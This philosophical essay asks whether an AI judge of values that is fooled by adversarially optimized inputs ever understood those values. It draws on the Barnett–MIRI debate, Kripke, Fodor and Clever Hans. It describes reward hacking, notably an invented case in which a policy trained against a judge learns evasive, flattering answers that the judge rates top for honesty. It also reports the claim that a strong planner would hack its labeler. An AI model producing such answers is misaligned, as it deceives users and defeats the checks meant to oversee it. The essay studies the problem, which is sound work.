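# Whether Understanding Human Values Requires Robustness to Adversarially Optimized Inputs

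## What is at issue when an AI judge of value is fooled?

Developers of language models often use one AI model to judge the output of another. The judge reads an answer, a plan or a piece of code and returns a rating, which the developer uses to train the second model or filter its output. Ratings from a model cost far less than ratings from people, and on ordinary material the two often agree. A known weakness of the practice is that optimizing against a judge can produce outputs that the judge rates highly but people reject when they read them. Researchers disagree about whether such an output shows that the judge never grasped the value it was rating, or that it grasped the value and made a mistake.

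In an invented but ordinary case, a company wants an assistant that is kind and honest. It uses a language model as a judge to rate answers from 1 to 10 on both qualities, and finds that a few hundred of the ratings mostly match those of its own staff. Then it trains a second model to get high ratings from the judge. The answers improve for a while, but later they change character. When a user asks whether her business plan is sound, the second model writes three paragraphs in which it promises complete candor, praises her courage in asking, and admits to unspecified doubts, but never says whether the plan is sound. The judge gives this answer 10 for both kindness and honesty, while the staff find it evasive and faintly insulting.

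### How ratings become a search for errors

An AI judge here is any model whose ratings of outputs or plans serve as a reward or a filter. The policy is the model that developers train, or search over, to get high ratings from the judge.

One kind of AI judge is the reward model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, and developers train the reward model on these choices, then use it to fine-tune the language model (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, *SEAL*). The reward model usually gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). The probability that a person prefers answer *a* to answer *b* is then σ(*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices, so the data constrain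 the scores only on the kinds of answers that people compared.

In AI feedback, a language model replaces the people who judge answers. The developer asks it to grade an answer or choose the better of two, often with a list of written principles in the prompt, such as an instruction to prefer the less misleading answer. Its judgments can train a reward model or serve directly as the reward. The policy's reward still depends on how a network interprets the principles, even though writing a principle in plain English seems a quicker way to make a model honest than collecting ten thousand human comparisons.

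Whatever form the judge takes, the policy writes an answer, the judge scores it, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. In effect, this process searches for the judge's mistakes, even if nobody wants it to. The judge's score for an answer *y* can be written as *J*(*y*) = *V*(*y*) + *e*(*y*), where *V* is the verdict a careful person would give and *e* is the judge's error. Because the algorithm receives only the sum, it favors an answer that scores well through a large positive error as much as one that scores well because it is good.

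Suppose an AI judge errs badly on one answer in 10,000, giving a 10 to something that deserves a 2, while the best sound answers get a 9. If a company inspects 500 answers at random, it has about a 95 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. If it generates 10,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest rating, it has a 63 percent chance of keeping a bad one. Training goes further than picking from a sample because each highly rated answer makes similar answers more common, so the policy can end up regularly producing answers that exploit an error that was rare at first. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the original model, which limits the search, but training still rewards any of the judge's errors that the search reaches.

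An adversarially optimized input is the product of a search like this one for whatever makes a system give a chosen or wrong answer. The term does not imply that anyone intends harm. Nobody at the company wanted evasive answers, and training can lead the policy to give them even if it has no representation of the judge. Natural inputs are those that a system meets without anyone searching for its mistakes. An adversarial example is an adversarially optimized input that the system gets wrong and a careful person gets right, such as the answer about the business plan.

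Some failures under training have little to do with the judge's understanding. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) examines an experiment in which the judge had to rate arguments about a story without receiving the story. Without it, a judge, whether human or AI, cannot reward correctness and probably rewards whatever sounds plausible.

### Understanding a value and caring about it

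Understanding a value, in the sense at issue, means grasping it in a way that explains why one's judgments about it are right. Philosophers disagree about what that takes. Caring about a value is different, because it depends on one's aims. A swindler, for example, may know exactly what his victims value and use that knowledge against them.

The distinction dominated the discussion of Matthew Barnett's essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Much of the essay concerns the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that has long warned about advanced AI. In a passage that Barnett quotes, MIRI researchers point out that people can learn what natural selection "intended" sex for and still see nothing wrong with contraceptives. Understanding the process that made them does not change their preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's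 co-founder, made the same distinction in reply to Barnett, saying that it is comparatively easy to get human values into an AI's predictions but hard to get them into its preferences. Another participant gave as a reason that contact with the world corrects false beliefs, since a system that reasons badly about human psychology will probably reason badly about much else, but a system with the wrong goals can predict the economy as well as one with the right goals.

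Some questioned whether the line is sharp in language models. One argued that training can correct preferences too, because developers choose what to reward and can penalize a bad action as reliably as a false statement. Another noted that when a model is in use, it writes what it predicts a helpful assistant would write.

A fooled judge raises a question about understanding. The company needs ratings that track honesty, but doesn't need the judge to want people to be honest. It can ask whether the judge understands honesty without settling what either model aims at. A judge that doesn't care about honesty could understand it perfectly and still misreport, but that is a different fault from being fooled.

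### Barnett's argument and the labeler objection

For years, MIRI's writers had illustrated why aligning AI is difficult with stories of wishes that go wrong. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, a man wishes for his mother to be farther from the center of a burning building but does not specify that she should be alive and unharmed. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, used the example of the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which fills a cauldron as told but also floods the room.

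Barnett thought these stories were relevant to what MIRI called value identification, the problem of picking out valuable outcomes for an advanced AI and telling them apart from worthless ones. He argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model, had brought a solution much closer. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant rather than what they literally said. It could also tell good outcomes from bad ones, at least in text, nearly as well as an average person. He thought it unreasonable to require better than ordinary human judgment.

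Barnett's critics often overlooked his further condition that the system must tell people its judgments. A system that understands human values might still lie about them or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 answers when asked. Developers could therefore use a later model as an approximate "human value function", which takes an outcome and returns how good it is. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and he left open how hard it would be to make an AI pursue what such a function rates highly.

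The replies from MIRI were unenthusiastic. Yudkowsky said that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human approval. One respondent observed that a short program could just as well phone a random person and ask what is good, and that the existence of people with human-level moral judgment had not solved the problem. Defenders of Barnett answered that a model can be queried millions of times and can take in far more of a decision's context than a stranger on the telephone. Soares objected that answering ethical dilemmas does not amount to identifying concepts that are safe to optimize for, an objection that others later developed.

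Barnett's evidence came almost entirely from natural inputs, and he claimed little beyond them. He accepted, with one caveat on another point, a reader's summary that GPT-4's version of human values withstands almost all "non-adversarial" disturbances in practice. The reader also acknowledged that a future AI might try to hack the model for adversarial results. When a commenter asked whether he meant to use such a model as a reward model for training a more capable agent, Barnett said this was basically his proposal and put the chance that the general strategy would work above 50 percent. He also expected "weird bugs" if a superintelligence optimized a human-level specification of values to the extreme.

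The best-known statement of the hacking worry is in Zack Davis's *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023), a fictional dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and the more hopeful Simplicia. Doomimir begins with the slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care. He separately objects that nobody can train a superintelligence by having people label good plans, because a powerful enough planner will work out how to hack the human labeler. Some people imagine that a language model has learned human values, so a program could simply ask it what is good. Doomimir thinks the planner would then hack the language model, and "it's the same problem either way."

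Simplicia does not dispute the mechanism, but she asks whether anyone needs planners that powerful and suggests that many cheap, clever and obedient systems might be enough. A commenter replied more bluntly that developers should not build agents that exploit adversarial inputs.

Doomimir's objection applies to both human and machine labelers. If people understand human values, as nearly everyone in the debate grants, then the fact that a labeler can be hacked doesn't by itself prove that it lacks understanding. Concluding that the model lacks understanding requires a further premise, such as that it is fooled more easily than a person would be, or in stranger cases.

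### Three claims and two positions

The exchange conflates three claims about a judge: that it understands the value it rates, that it is reliable on inputs found by search, and that a developer can safely maximize its score. The third claim means that a developer could train a policy against the judge as hard as possible and be content with the result.

Reliability under search has a strict connection with safe maximization. Let *S* be the set of answers a policy could produce, and suppose the judge's error never exceeds ε on any of them, so that |*J*(*y*) − *V*(*y*)| ≤ ε even for the worst *y* in *S*. This is robustness, and it asks far more than a small average error. Let *y*\* be the answer the judge rates highest and *b* the answer that is truly best. Then

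*V*(*y*\*) ≥ *J*(*y*\*) − ε ≥ *J*(*b*) − ε ≥ *V*(*b*) − 2ε.

The top-rated answer falls short of the best by at most 2ε. For example, if the judge is never off by more than half a point on the company's scale, its top-rated answer is at most one point worse than the best. The guarantee no longer holds if the policy finds answers outside *S*, and it is only as reliable as the judgment of the careful person who supplies *V*.

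An unreliable judge can still give its highest score to an excellent answer. For example, a judge might wrongly give low marks to half of all good answers, but a search for the highest-scoring answer favors only the errors that make scores too high.

Understanding concerns why *J* agrees with *V* where it does, which the inequality doesn't address. A pocket calculator is right about every sum in its range, but hardly anyone thinks it understands numbers, so robustness can exist without understanding. The dispute is about whether understanding can exist without robustness. GPT-4's sensible answers are relevant to whether it understands, while Doomimir's objection concerns whether anyone should maximize its verdicts, so both arguments could be sound.

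On one view, the judge's rating of the evasive answer about the business plan shows that it had been responding to phrases of candor all along. It would still have passed the company's check, because answers that sound honest nearly always are honest in natural inputs. Such a cue is a shortcut, since it accompanies the right answer without being what makes it right. Training then produced an answer that sounded honest but wasn't, and the judge rated it by how it sounded. Doomimir argues similarly that good results on material resembling the training data do not show that an AI has internalized anyone's preferences. One commenter on Barnett's essay went further and treated having values as practically the same thing as matching people's reliability under adversarial cues. The commenter also noted that a fair test would have to be adversarial toward machines while excluding certain tricks that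 work on people, and that the choice of tricks might be nothing but bias. Unless someone can justify that choice, the test might imply that people do not understand their own values either.

On the opposing view, understanding and robustness are separate achievements. Someone who has measured two lines and knows they are equal may still see one as longer, yet nobody concludes that she lacks the concept of length. The judge also rated many new answers sensibly, which any explanation based on shortcuts must account for. Simplicia cites a small network that was trained on 80 percent of the possible addition problems modulo 59 (sums in which only the remainder after division by 59 counts) and learned a real rule that also solved the rest. This is evidence about what training can produce in arithmetic, where the rule is short and exact, but it gives less reason to think that training produces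 a comparable rule for honesty. *The Standard Analogy*, another dialogue in which Simplicia speaks, adds that adversarial examples against image classifiers hardened by adversarial training also affect human perception, which suggests that human and machine errors can become more alike. One critic of Barnett thought language models were plainly too fragile to serve as reward models under heavy optimization, but granted that people would fail too.

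This second view also has a problem. If every error that a search finds counts as a lapse by a judge that has the concept, then no such error could show that a judge lacks it. Defenders of the view have to say how a judge with no concept of honesty would have treated the answer about the business plan differently.

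## Does understanding require being right about every input?

The claim that a fooled judge never understood is hard to assess without specifying how accurate the judge would have to be. There are at least three possible standards. In each, the judge is correct on an input *x* if its rating *J*(*x*) is within a small tolerance ε of a careful person's verdict *V*(*x*).

Average accuracy, the most modest of the standards, requires the judge to be correct on nearly all natural inputs:

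Pr( |*J*(*x*) − *V*(*x*)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ, for *x* drawn at random from natural inputs,

where δ is the error rate that the judge's users can live with. A company that compares a few hundred ratings with those of its own staff is estimating this probability.

Local robustness requires the judge to be correct on every input within a set distance *r* of a natural one:

|*J*(*x*′) − *V*(*x*′)| ≤ ε, for every natural *x* and every *x*′ with *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *r*.

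The distance *d* might count changed words or add up pixel changes. The formula uses the careful person's verdict on the altered input because a tiny edit can change the right answer. Deleting "not" from "I did not take the money" turns a denial into a confession, so a judge that ignored every small edit would also fail.

Total correctness removes the limit on distance and requires the judge to be correct on every input anyone could give it, as long as a careful person would have a verdict on that input.

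Total correctness implies local robustness, which implies average accuracy, but the reverse does not hold. If each word in a 300-word answer has five plausible substitutes, changing up to three words gives about 558 million variants. A judge that errs on one variant in ten million gets about 56 wrong, so it lacks local robustness around that answer. Someone who checked a million variants at random would probably find no errors.

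No person is right about every input, so if understanding required that, nobody would understand anything. The open question is whether understanding requires more than being accurate on average, and if so, how much more.

### Explaining verdicts and reaching new ones

In one example, a care home plans to help new residents settle in by holding back their families' letters for three months and telling them that nobody has written. The plan describes this as a gentle season of rest and fresh beginnings. A careful person calls the plan cruel, but an AI judge gives it 9 out of 10 for kindness.

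The philosopher Alison Hills holds that understanding why an act is wrong takes more than a correct belief about the reason, since someone could get that belief from a trustworthy friend. A person who understands also grasps how the reason supports the verdict, so she can explain the verdict, draw it from the reason, and do the same in similar cases.

On this account, average accuracy is not enough. A judge could achieve it through a shortcut, such as relying on words common in plans that people approve of, without grasping the reasons. A reward model that returns only a number cannot explain anything, so it would not understand kindness in Hills's sense even if it met all three standards. A language model can write an explanation, but Hills also requires the ability to draw the verdict from the reason. A model may explain well why it is cruel to hide people's letters while its rating depends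 on something else.

Hills requires success in similar cases, but not in all of them. Smith (2014), in *Explanation, understanding, and control*, likewise requires that a person be able to use an explanation to form intentions across "a range of conceivable conditions". Philosophers still disagree about whether such abilities involve more than knowing the cause, and Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, places Hills among those who think they do. Neither position requires infallibility. We still say that a good translator understands French even if she occasionally mistranslates a sentence.

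### Dispositions to be wrong

Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that understanding is a disposition, or a complex of them, rather than a hidden mental event. Saying that someone can shoot means saying what he would do on many occasions. One bullseye may be luck, so an observer also considers his later shots, his record, his explanations and the advice he gives his neighbor. A modest number of varied performances usually settles whether he can shoot, even if none took place under the worst conditions an enemy could devise. Ryle regarded some errors as signs of skill, because only a person who knows some Russian can misread a Russian sentence.

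But the judge is also disposed to give the care-home plan a 9. If understanding consists in dispositions, we need to specify which ones count. Saul Kripke made this difficulty famous in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out his argument. A woman who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" she always meant "quus", a function that gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both functions, so the skeptic asks what fact about her makes 125 the right answer.

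One reply is that she would have said 125 if anyone had asked her earlier. Jackman reports that Kripke thought this missed the point, because people are disposed to make mistakes, so what she would have answered doesn't settle what she should have answered. Suppose she reliably forgets to carry when she is tired. If her dispositions fixed what she means, her tired answers would be correct answers to a slightly different problem, and she could never get a sum wrong. Kripke added that her dispositions don't cover every sum, since some numbers are too long for anyone to take in. This counts against the view that understanding requires total correctness, even for addition.

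The argument applies directly to the judge. We can call a plan *quind* if it is kind, or if it is one of the unkind plans that the judge rates highly. As a measure of quindness, the judge has never made a mistake. Its behavior alone cannot show whether it was tracking kindness and made a mistake or tracking quindness all along. People who call the 9 an error, whether or not they think the judge understands, are using a standard that comes from something other than the judge's behavior.

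The developer supplies one such standard by labeling the scale "kindness", and by that standard the score of 9 is wrong. But this error doesn't show that anything inside the judge represents kindness, since a thermometer labeled "kindness" would also give wrong readings.

David Lewis looked to the world for the standard of correctness, arguing that addition is a more natural function than quaddition, so a person whose behavior fits both means addition. By the same reasoning, kindness is a better candidate than kindness with an irregular list of exceptions, and an interpreter should treat the exceptions as errors. Critics doubt that one notion of naturalness covers both properties and mathematical functions. Naturalness also doesn't rule out that an AI judge relies on a shortcut, since "worded warmly" is at least as simple as "kind".

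### Errors that depend on correct uses

Jerry Fodor proposed a way to tell errors from correct uses without assuming what a symbol means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains it with a mental symbol that dogs trigger and that foxes also trigger in poor light. If its causes give the symbol its meaning, why does it mean *dog* instead of *dog or fox in poor light*? Fodor answered that foxes trigger the symbol only because people mistake them for dogs. If dogs stopped triggering it, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still trigger it if foxes stopped.

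This dependence must hold at a single time, so the order in which the links arose doesn't matter. Pavlov's dog salivates at a bell because it first salivated at food, but that history doesn't make its salivation a thought about food.

The result of Fodor's test for the care-home plan depends on how the judge reached its rating of 9. The judge may have misread the plan, perhaps thinking the residents had requested the "season of rest". If so, the plan scores well only because kind plans do, and its rating would fall if the judge stopped rating kind plans highly. The error depends on the correct high ratings, so a high rating still means *kind*.

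If the judge responds to warm wording, however, kind and cruel plans both score well because of their wording. Kind plans would stop getting high ratings if warm wording no longer produced them. In Fodor's terms, a high rating therefore means *warmly worded*, and the judge applies its own concept correctly even when it gives a warmly worded cruel plan a high rating.

A search might also find a string of meaningless characters that raises any plan's score to 9. The string resembles neither kindness nor warm wording, and it might still raise the score even if nothing else did. Fodor's critics Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised a parallel problem about people. A carefully placed microelectrode could presumably trigger almost any symbol in a brain, whether or not anything else triggers it. Nearly every human concept would then fail Fodor's conditions, taken strictly. Failing them because of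 a nonsense string therefore does not show that a judge lacks the concept of kindness.

Another objection is that nobody has explained why foxes' triggering the symbol should depend on dogs' triggering it, unless the symbol already means *dog*. Even if Fodor is right, he has explained only what a symbol is about, which is less than Hills asks for. A child can use the word "dog" to refer to dogs long before the child can explain anything about them.

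### Competence under suitable conditions

Another way to set errors aside is to consider only good conditions. Jared Warren answers Kripke that a person means addition if she is stably disposed to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, where she is clearheaded rather than drunk, exhausted or affected by strange chemicals. Her disposition is stable if the ratio of wrong answers to right ones shrinks toward zero as she answers more questions. This amounts to requiring average accuracy in normal situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that infinitely many functions differ from addition somewhere, so a description of sober, wakeful circumstances cannot exclude them all unless it already assumes that she means addition.

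Ernest Sosa, who treats knowledge as a kind of skilled success, also ties competence to conditions. On his account, someone can drive well if she would succeed when she tried, given that she was in suitable shape and in a suitable situation. A good driver therefore keeps her skill when she is asleep and in no shape to drive, or when the road is icy and the situation is unsuitable. Likewise, an archer can be skilled even if she would miss in a hurricane. Sosa holds that what counts as suitable depends largely on the interests of the people who care about the skill.

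On this view, the same AI judge can be competent for one use and incompetent for another without any change inside it. If a company uses a judge to grade ordinary plans, average accuracy on those plans may be all the competence it needs. If the company also trains a policy against the judge, it needs the judge to grade the optimized plans well too, and it cannot excuse the judge's errors by calling those plans unsuitable.

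Linguists and psychologists draw a related distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when using that knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, credits the distinction to Noam Chomsky. Native English speakers sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday" or fail to follow a sentence with several nested clauses. They know the grammar but make these mistakes because their attention and memory are limited. An English speaker who understands no Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the knowledge itself.

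Firestone mainly argues that failures can mislead as much as successes. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stared longer, apparently surprised, when psychologists showed them objects that seemed to float. Their poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. Machines also work under constraints that people don't share. An image classifier usually has to choose from a fixed list of labels and cannot answer that a picture merely looks like a crossword puzzle. An AI judge that must return a number from 1 to 10 is similarly constrained if it cannot report that a plan is odd.

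In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define the distinction between performance and competence without relying on a human notion of knowledge. Performance is how closely behavior matches a standard of success, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They describe several factors that can keep performance from reflecting competence, including the form of the question. In experiments they discuss, Hu and Frank gave language models pairs of sentences such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". The models often did better when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences than when they asked the models which sentence was better.

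Another is interference inside the network. Researchers found that small networks trained on modular addition, which Simplicia cites, can learn a general method while memorized answers still cause errors on new problems, until further training removes the memorized answers. A network can therefore have the right method and still give the wrong answer. An AI judge might likewise contain one process that detects cruelty and another that rewards warm phrasing and sometimes outweighs the first. Whether real judges work this way is an empirical question, but because they might, a bad rating alone doesn't show that a judge lacks the relevant concept.

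### Abilities that fail nearby

The best case for a robustness requirement starts from abilities in general. An archer who hits the target only when the wind blows at exactly three miles an hour doesn't know how to shoot, even if the wind has blown at that speed all her life. Someone with an ability must still be able to use it when the circumstances are slightly different. Philosophers often call these slightly different circumstances nearby possible situations, meaning ones that could easily have arisen.

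Adversarial examples look like this kind of failure. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a picture of a panda that researchers altered too slightly for people to notice. An image classifier labeled the altered picture a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. The researchers worried that such networks had built a "Potemkin village" that was convincing on natural data but had nothing behind the façade. If changing three words can make a judge call a cruel plan kind, its grasp of kindness seems poor.

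The argument works only if the altered input is nearby in the sense that matters for abilities, which depends on how easily a situation could come about, not on distance in pixels or words. A door lock with a six-digit code might have a fault that makes it open to one wrong code as well. Even if that code is a single digit away from others that visitors have tried, the fault can go unnoticed for years. The lock keeps out anyone who makes a few guesses, but not a burglar with a device that tries all million codes.

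The 56 bad variants of the 300-word answer are like the faulty code. Each differs from a natural answer by at most three words, but a writer who picked variants at random would hit one about once in ten million tries. They are remote possibilities for a judge that grades ordinary text, but they become nearby ones when the judge supplies the reward in training, because the training is a search for them. So, by the argument from nearby possibilities, a judge used this way lacks the ability to rate optimized answers reliably.

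Extending the argument to understanding has an odd result. Suppose a company uses a judge to grade plans, then starts training a policy against it. If understanding depends on which situations are close, and the training brings bad ones close, then the judge stops understanding kindness when the training starts, even though its parameters haven't changed.

A defender of the requirement can reply that the search only exposes a weakness that was already there. One answer comes from Sosa, who denies that a skillful success must also be a safe one. An archer's shot can display her skill even if a gust could easily have blown the arrow off course, because her skill still explains why the arrow landed where it did.

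Defenders of the requirement are right that the comparison with the gust is imperfect. Wind acts on the arrow from outside, but nothing interferes with the judge that misrates an altered plan, and it has the whole text in the usual format. The plan may be unusual only in that a search selected it because the judge gets it wrong. An observer can recognize darkness or drunkenness without knowing the right answer, but can't recognize that the judge has misrated a plan without knowing the right rating. Some errors also occur without a search. Firestone mentions a classifier that mistook an overturned school bus on a snowy road for a snowplow. Nobody can dismiss such errors as remote possibilities when they turn up in ordinary use.

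Hills's account suggests that shared reasons are a better measure of closeness, because two plans can share their reasons and have few words in common. If the care-home plan is rewritten in flat administrative prose, the staff still lie to the residents and cut them off from their families. If the judge now gives it a 2, the original rating depended on the wording. The judge has then failed on the kind of similar case that understanding should cover, whether a search or a sentimental manager produced the original plan. On this view, understanding requires correct verdicts in most cases that depend on the same reasons. A judge can be accurate on average and still fall short of this if warm wording and kindness nearly always go together in natural plans. It can also meet the requirement but lack local robustness if its errors are few and scattered among hundreds of millions of variants.

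### When the competence defense excuses too much

If every condition under which a system errs counted as unsuitable, a coin would be a competent weather forecaster, because it would be judged only on the days it was right. People who argue that a fooled judge is still competent therefore need to say what would show that it isn't.

The distinction has sometimes counted against the system under study. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers do not learn to speak, and their vocal tracts could explain why. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made the vocal tract explanation much weaker. Firestone treats a result about image networks in the same way. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to say whether two shapes were the same or different, and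 all nine stayed at or near chance. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network showed no measurable learning after a million. Blurred vision, a shortage of labels and a task designed around human strengths could not explain the failure.

The excuse was specific enough to test in each case. For an AI judge, that means naming the interfering factor before checking whether removing it helps. Millière and Rathkopf describe a language model that has to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks into jars and has to buy larger jars because the "____ were too big". With little computation, the model's top answer is "jars". When researchers let the same network run for more internal steps, its top answer becomes "glow sticks". The interfering factor was the limit on computation, and the researchers removed it without changing what the network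 had learned.

Retraining a network is weaker evidence of what it already understood. Firestone discusses networks that classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Networks of the same type used shape after training on images in which texture was useless, and he concludes that the earlier ones had been able to use shape but hadn't needed to. The result shows that such networks can learn to use shape, but not that the earlier ones had a grasp of shape they failed to express, just as passing a Mandarin course doesn't show that the student knew Mandarin beforehand. If a company retrains its judge on a thousand warm and cruel plans and the errors stop, it has learned little about what the old judge understood.

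Under a test that Millière and Rathkopf also give, a difficulty is external to a competence if the cause of the failure lies in parts of the system that do not explain its successes. The defense succeeds if a process that detects cruelty produces the judge's accurate ratings, and a separate response to warm phrasing overrides that process on the care-home plan. If the response to phrasing produces the accurate ratings too, the defense fails, much as it did for Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his questioner.

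An example from the test's own field shows a weakness in the test. People lose track of nested sentences because their memory is limited, but they use the same memory to understand short sentences, so a strict reading of the test would imply that they don't know grammar. The test therefore needs a way to distinguish a part that runs out of capacity from one that responds to the wrong thing, and a diagram of the parts will not always provide one.

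Disputes can also stall over which of a test's demands are external to the ability being tested. Language models did well on puzzles that ask for the next step in a pattern of letters, but their scores dropped when Lewis and Mitchell scrambled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting, which language models do badly without help. This is a better defense than just calling the input adversarial, because it predicts that a model given a counting tool should score well again.

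According to Inframethodology's blog post *Performance and Competence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks holds that people may infer a general competence from one sophisticated performance by a human being but not from one by a machine. Millière and Rathkopf agree that such inferences about people rest on background knowledge of how people work, but they think the remedy is more evidence about machines. They recommend looking inside the network as the most direct way to find out whether something is suppressing its competence. However, researchers can find information there that the network barely uses. A pattern that marks the care-home plan as cruel would therefore help the judge's defenders only if the same pattern also lowers the judge's ratings of ordinary cruel plans.

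## When does an error show that earlier right answers had the wrong cause?

An error counts most heavily against a judge when it changes the explanation of the judge's earlier right answers. Suppose a man's friends consider him a wine expert because he can name the region of whatever they pour. Then somebody fills an empty Burgundy bottle with an Australian red, and he praises it as a Burgundy. Real experts misjudge wines too, so the mistake alone means little. But he may have been reading labels for years, and if so, none of his right answers showed any knowledge of wine. The best case against the judge that rated the care-home plan 9 for kindness is similar. Approving one cruel plan is bad in itself, but the rating also suggests that the judge had been rewarding warm wording when it rated kind plans highly.

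If the man got his right answers from the labels, the conclusion follows. One wrong answer doesn't establish that he did, because a label can also sway someone who knows wine. To find out, his friends would have to hide the labels and see whether he could still name the regions. The German psychologist Oskar Pfungst ran this kind of test on a horse called Clever Hans.

### Clever Hans

In the early twentieth century, a horse named Hans answered questions at exhibitions in Germany by tapping a forefoot. He appeared to do arithmetic, read, spell, name musical notes and know the calendar. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed these abilities were real. Hans also answered several other questioners correctly, so a trick by von Osten could not explain his success.

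In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes giving the horse the same kinds of problem both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. Shown cards with numerals on them, Hans tapped the right number in 98 percent of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8 percent of 49 trials when only the horse could see the card. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the men repeated each problem knowing the total, he got 29 right. A horse that could add would have done about equally well both times, since the sums were the same.

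Pfungst then looked for the sense Hans used to get the answer. He fitted the horse with large blinders and had the questioner stand either in view or out of sight. Hans answered correctly in 6 percent of the 35 trials in which he could not see the questioner and in 89 percent of the 56 trials in which he could. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort from them could not explain the difference.

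With smaller blinders, nobody could tell in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans had peered over the edge, and he answered 72 percent of those correctly. Von Osten counted these trials as ones in which the horse saw nothing, which would have put Hans's success without sight at about 53 percent and made it look as if he didn't need to see anyone. In a calendar test, Hans named the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates, but his keeper was standing by and happened to know those days. Pfungst reports that neither the keeper nor the horse could name the weekday for more remote dates.

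Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. Anyone who asked Hans a question leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof, and Hans started tapping. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. The questioners did not know they were doing it. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4, kept still until the horse had tapped 14 times, and got 14 as the answer. About 25 more trials like this had similar results. He could also make Hans tap without asking a question, by stooping to write a note.

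The signal also explained the horse's ordinary mistakes. If the questioner's head moved a little late, Hans tapped once too often, and spectators thought he had miscounted. They already knew he made such errors and did not think less of him for them. Hans was discredited because his accuracy fell from 98 percent to 8 percent when Pfungst kept the problem the same but made sure the questioner did not know the answer.

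A century later, a border collie named Rico passed a comparable test. His owners said he knew the names of more than 200 objects. Juliane Kaminski and colleagues laid out ten objects at a time in one room and had the owner ask for them from another, so that nobody's posture could guide the dog's choice. Rico fetched the right object 37 times out of 40. Hans had a slightly better record when his questioner could read the cards, but Rico succeeded when nobody could cue him.

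### How much an error found by search can show

Bayes' rule makes the difference between these experiments and a lone error more exact. Let *C* be the hypothesis that a cue produced a system's right answers, *U* the hypothesis that a grasp of the concept did, and *E* the new evidence. Then

odds of *C* over *U* after *E* = odds before *E* × P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | *U*).

Hans had almost no chance of getting only four of 49 right if he could read numerals as well as his record suggested, but that score was likely if he depended on the questioner. The difference is so large that the experiment should have persuaded even someone who began with great faith in the horse.

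Let *E* be the fact that a search found an input that an AI judge gets badly wrong. If the judge errs on 56 close variants of a 300-word answer, as in the earlier example, an exhaustive search will find those errors whether the judge grasps honesty or relies on a shortcut. The probability of *E* is close to 1 in both cases, so the ratio is also close to 1, and learning *E* should barely change anyone's opinion about which is true. The search can still provide evidence through what the error has in common with ordinary inputs, or how little effort it took to find.

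*Spartan Networks* (Menet, Gagnon and colleagues, 2018) compares neural networks to the horse Clever Hans on the basis of three observations about image classifiers: natural images almost always get the right label, adversarially altered ones often get a wrong label, and people can still classify the altered ones if they have enough time. The paper infers that the networks focus on features that are not essential to the category and do not capture the meaning of a picture. But all three observations would also hold for a judge with 56 scattered faults and a sound grasp of everything else. None of them comes from removing something from a natural image to see whether the network still labels it correctly.

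### Shortcuts in image classifiers

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that was good at picking out photographs of horses. Some of the horse photographs in its data carried a small tag naming their source, and the classifier was using the tag. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier stopped recognizing the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it classified the car as a horse. The pasted tag played the same role as Pfungst's deliberate nods. The result covers only the tagged photographs, though. The classifier must have used something else to recognize horses in untagged pictures, which may or may not have been another shortcut.

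The term "Clever Hans" is now common in machine learning. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses "Clever Hans behavior" as another name for relying on a shortcut. Pfungst found that Hans, the horse, responded to movements of the questioner's head, and that a questioner could direct him even while facing away. The survey instead repeats the popular story that Hans read people's faces.

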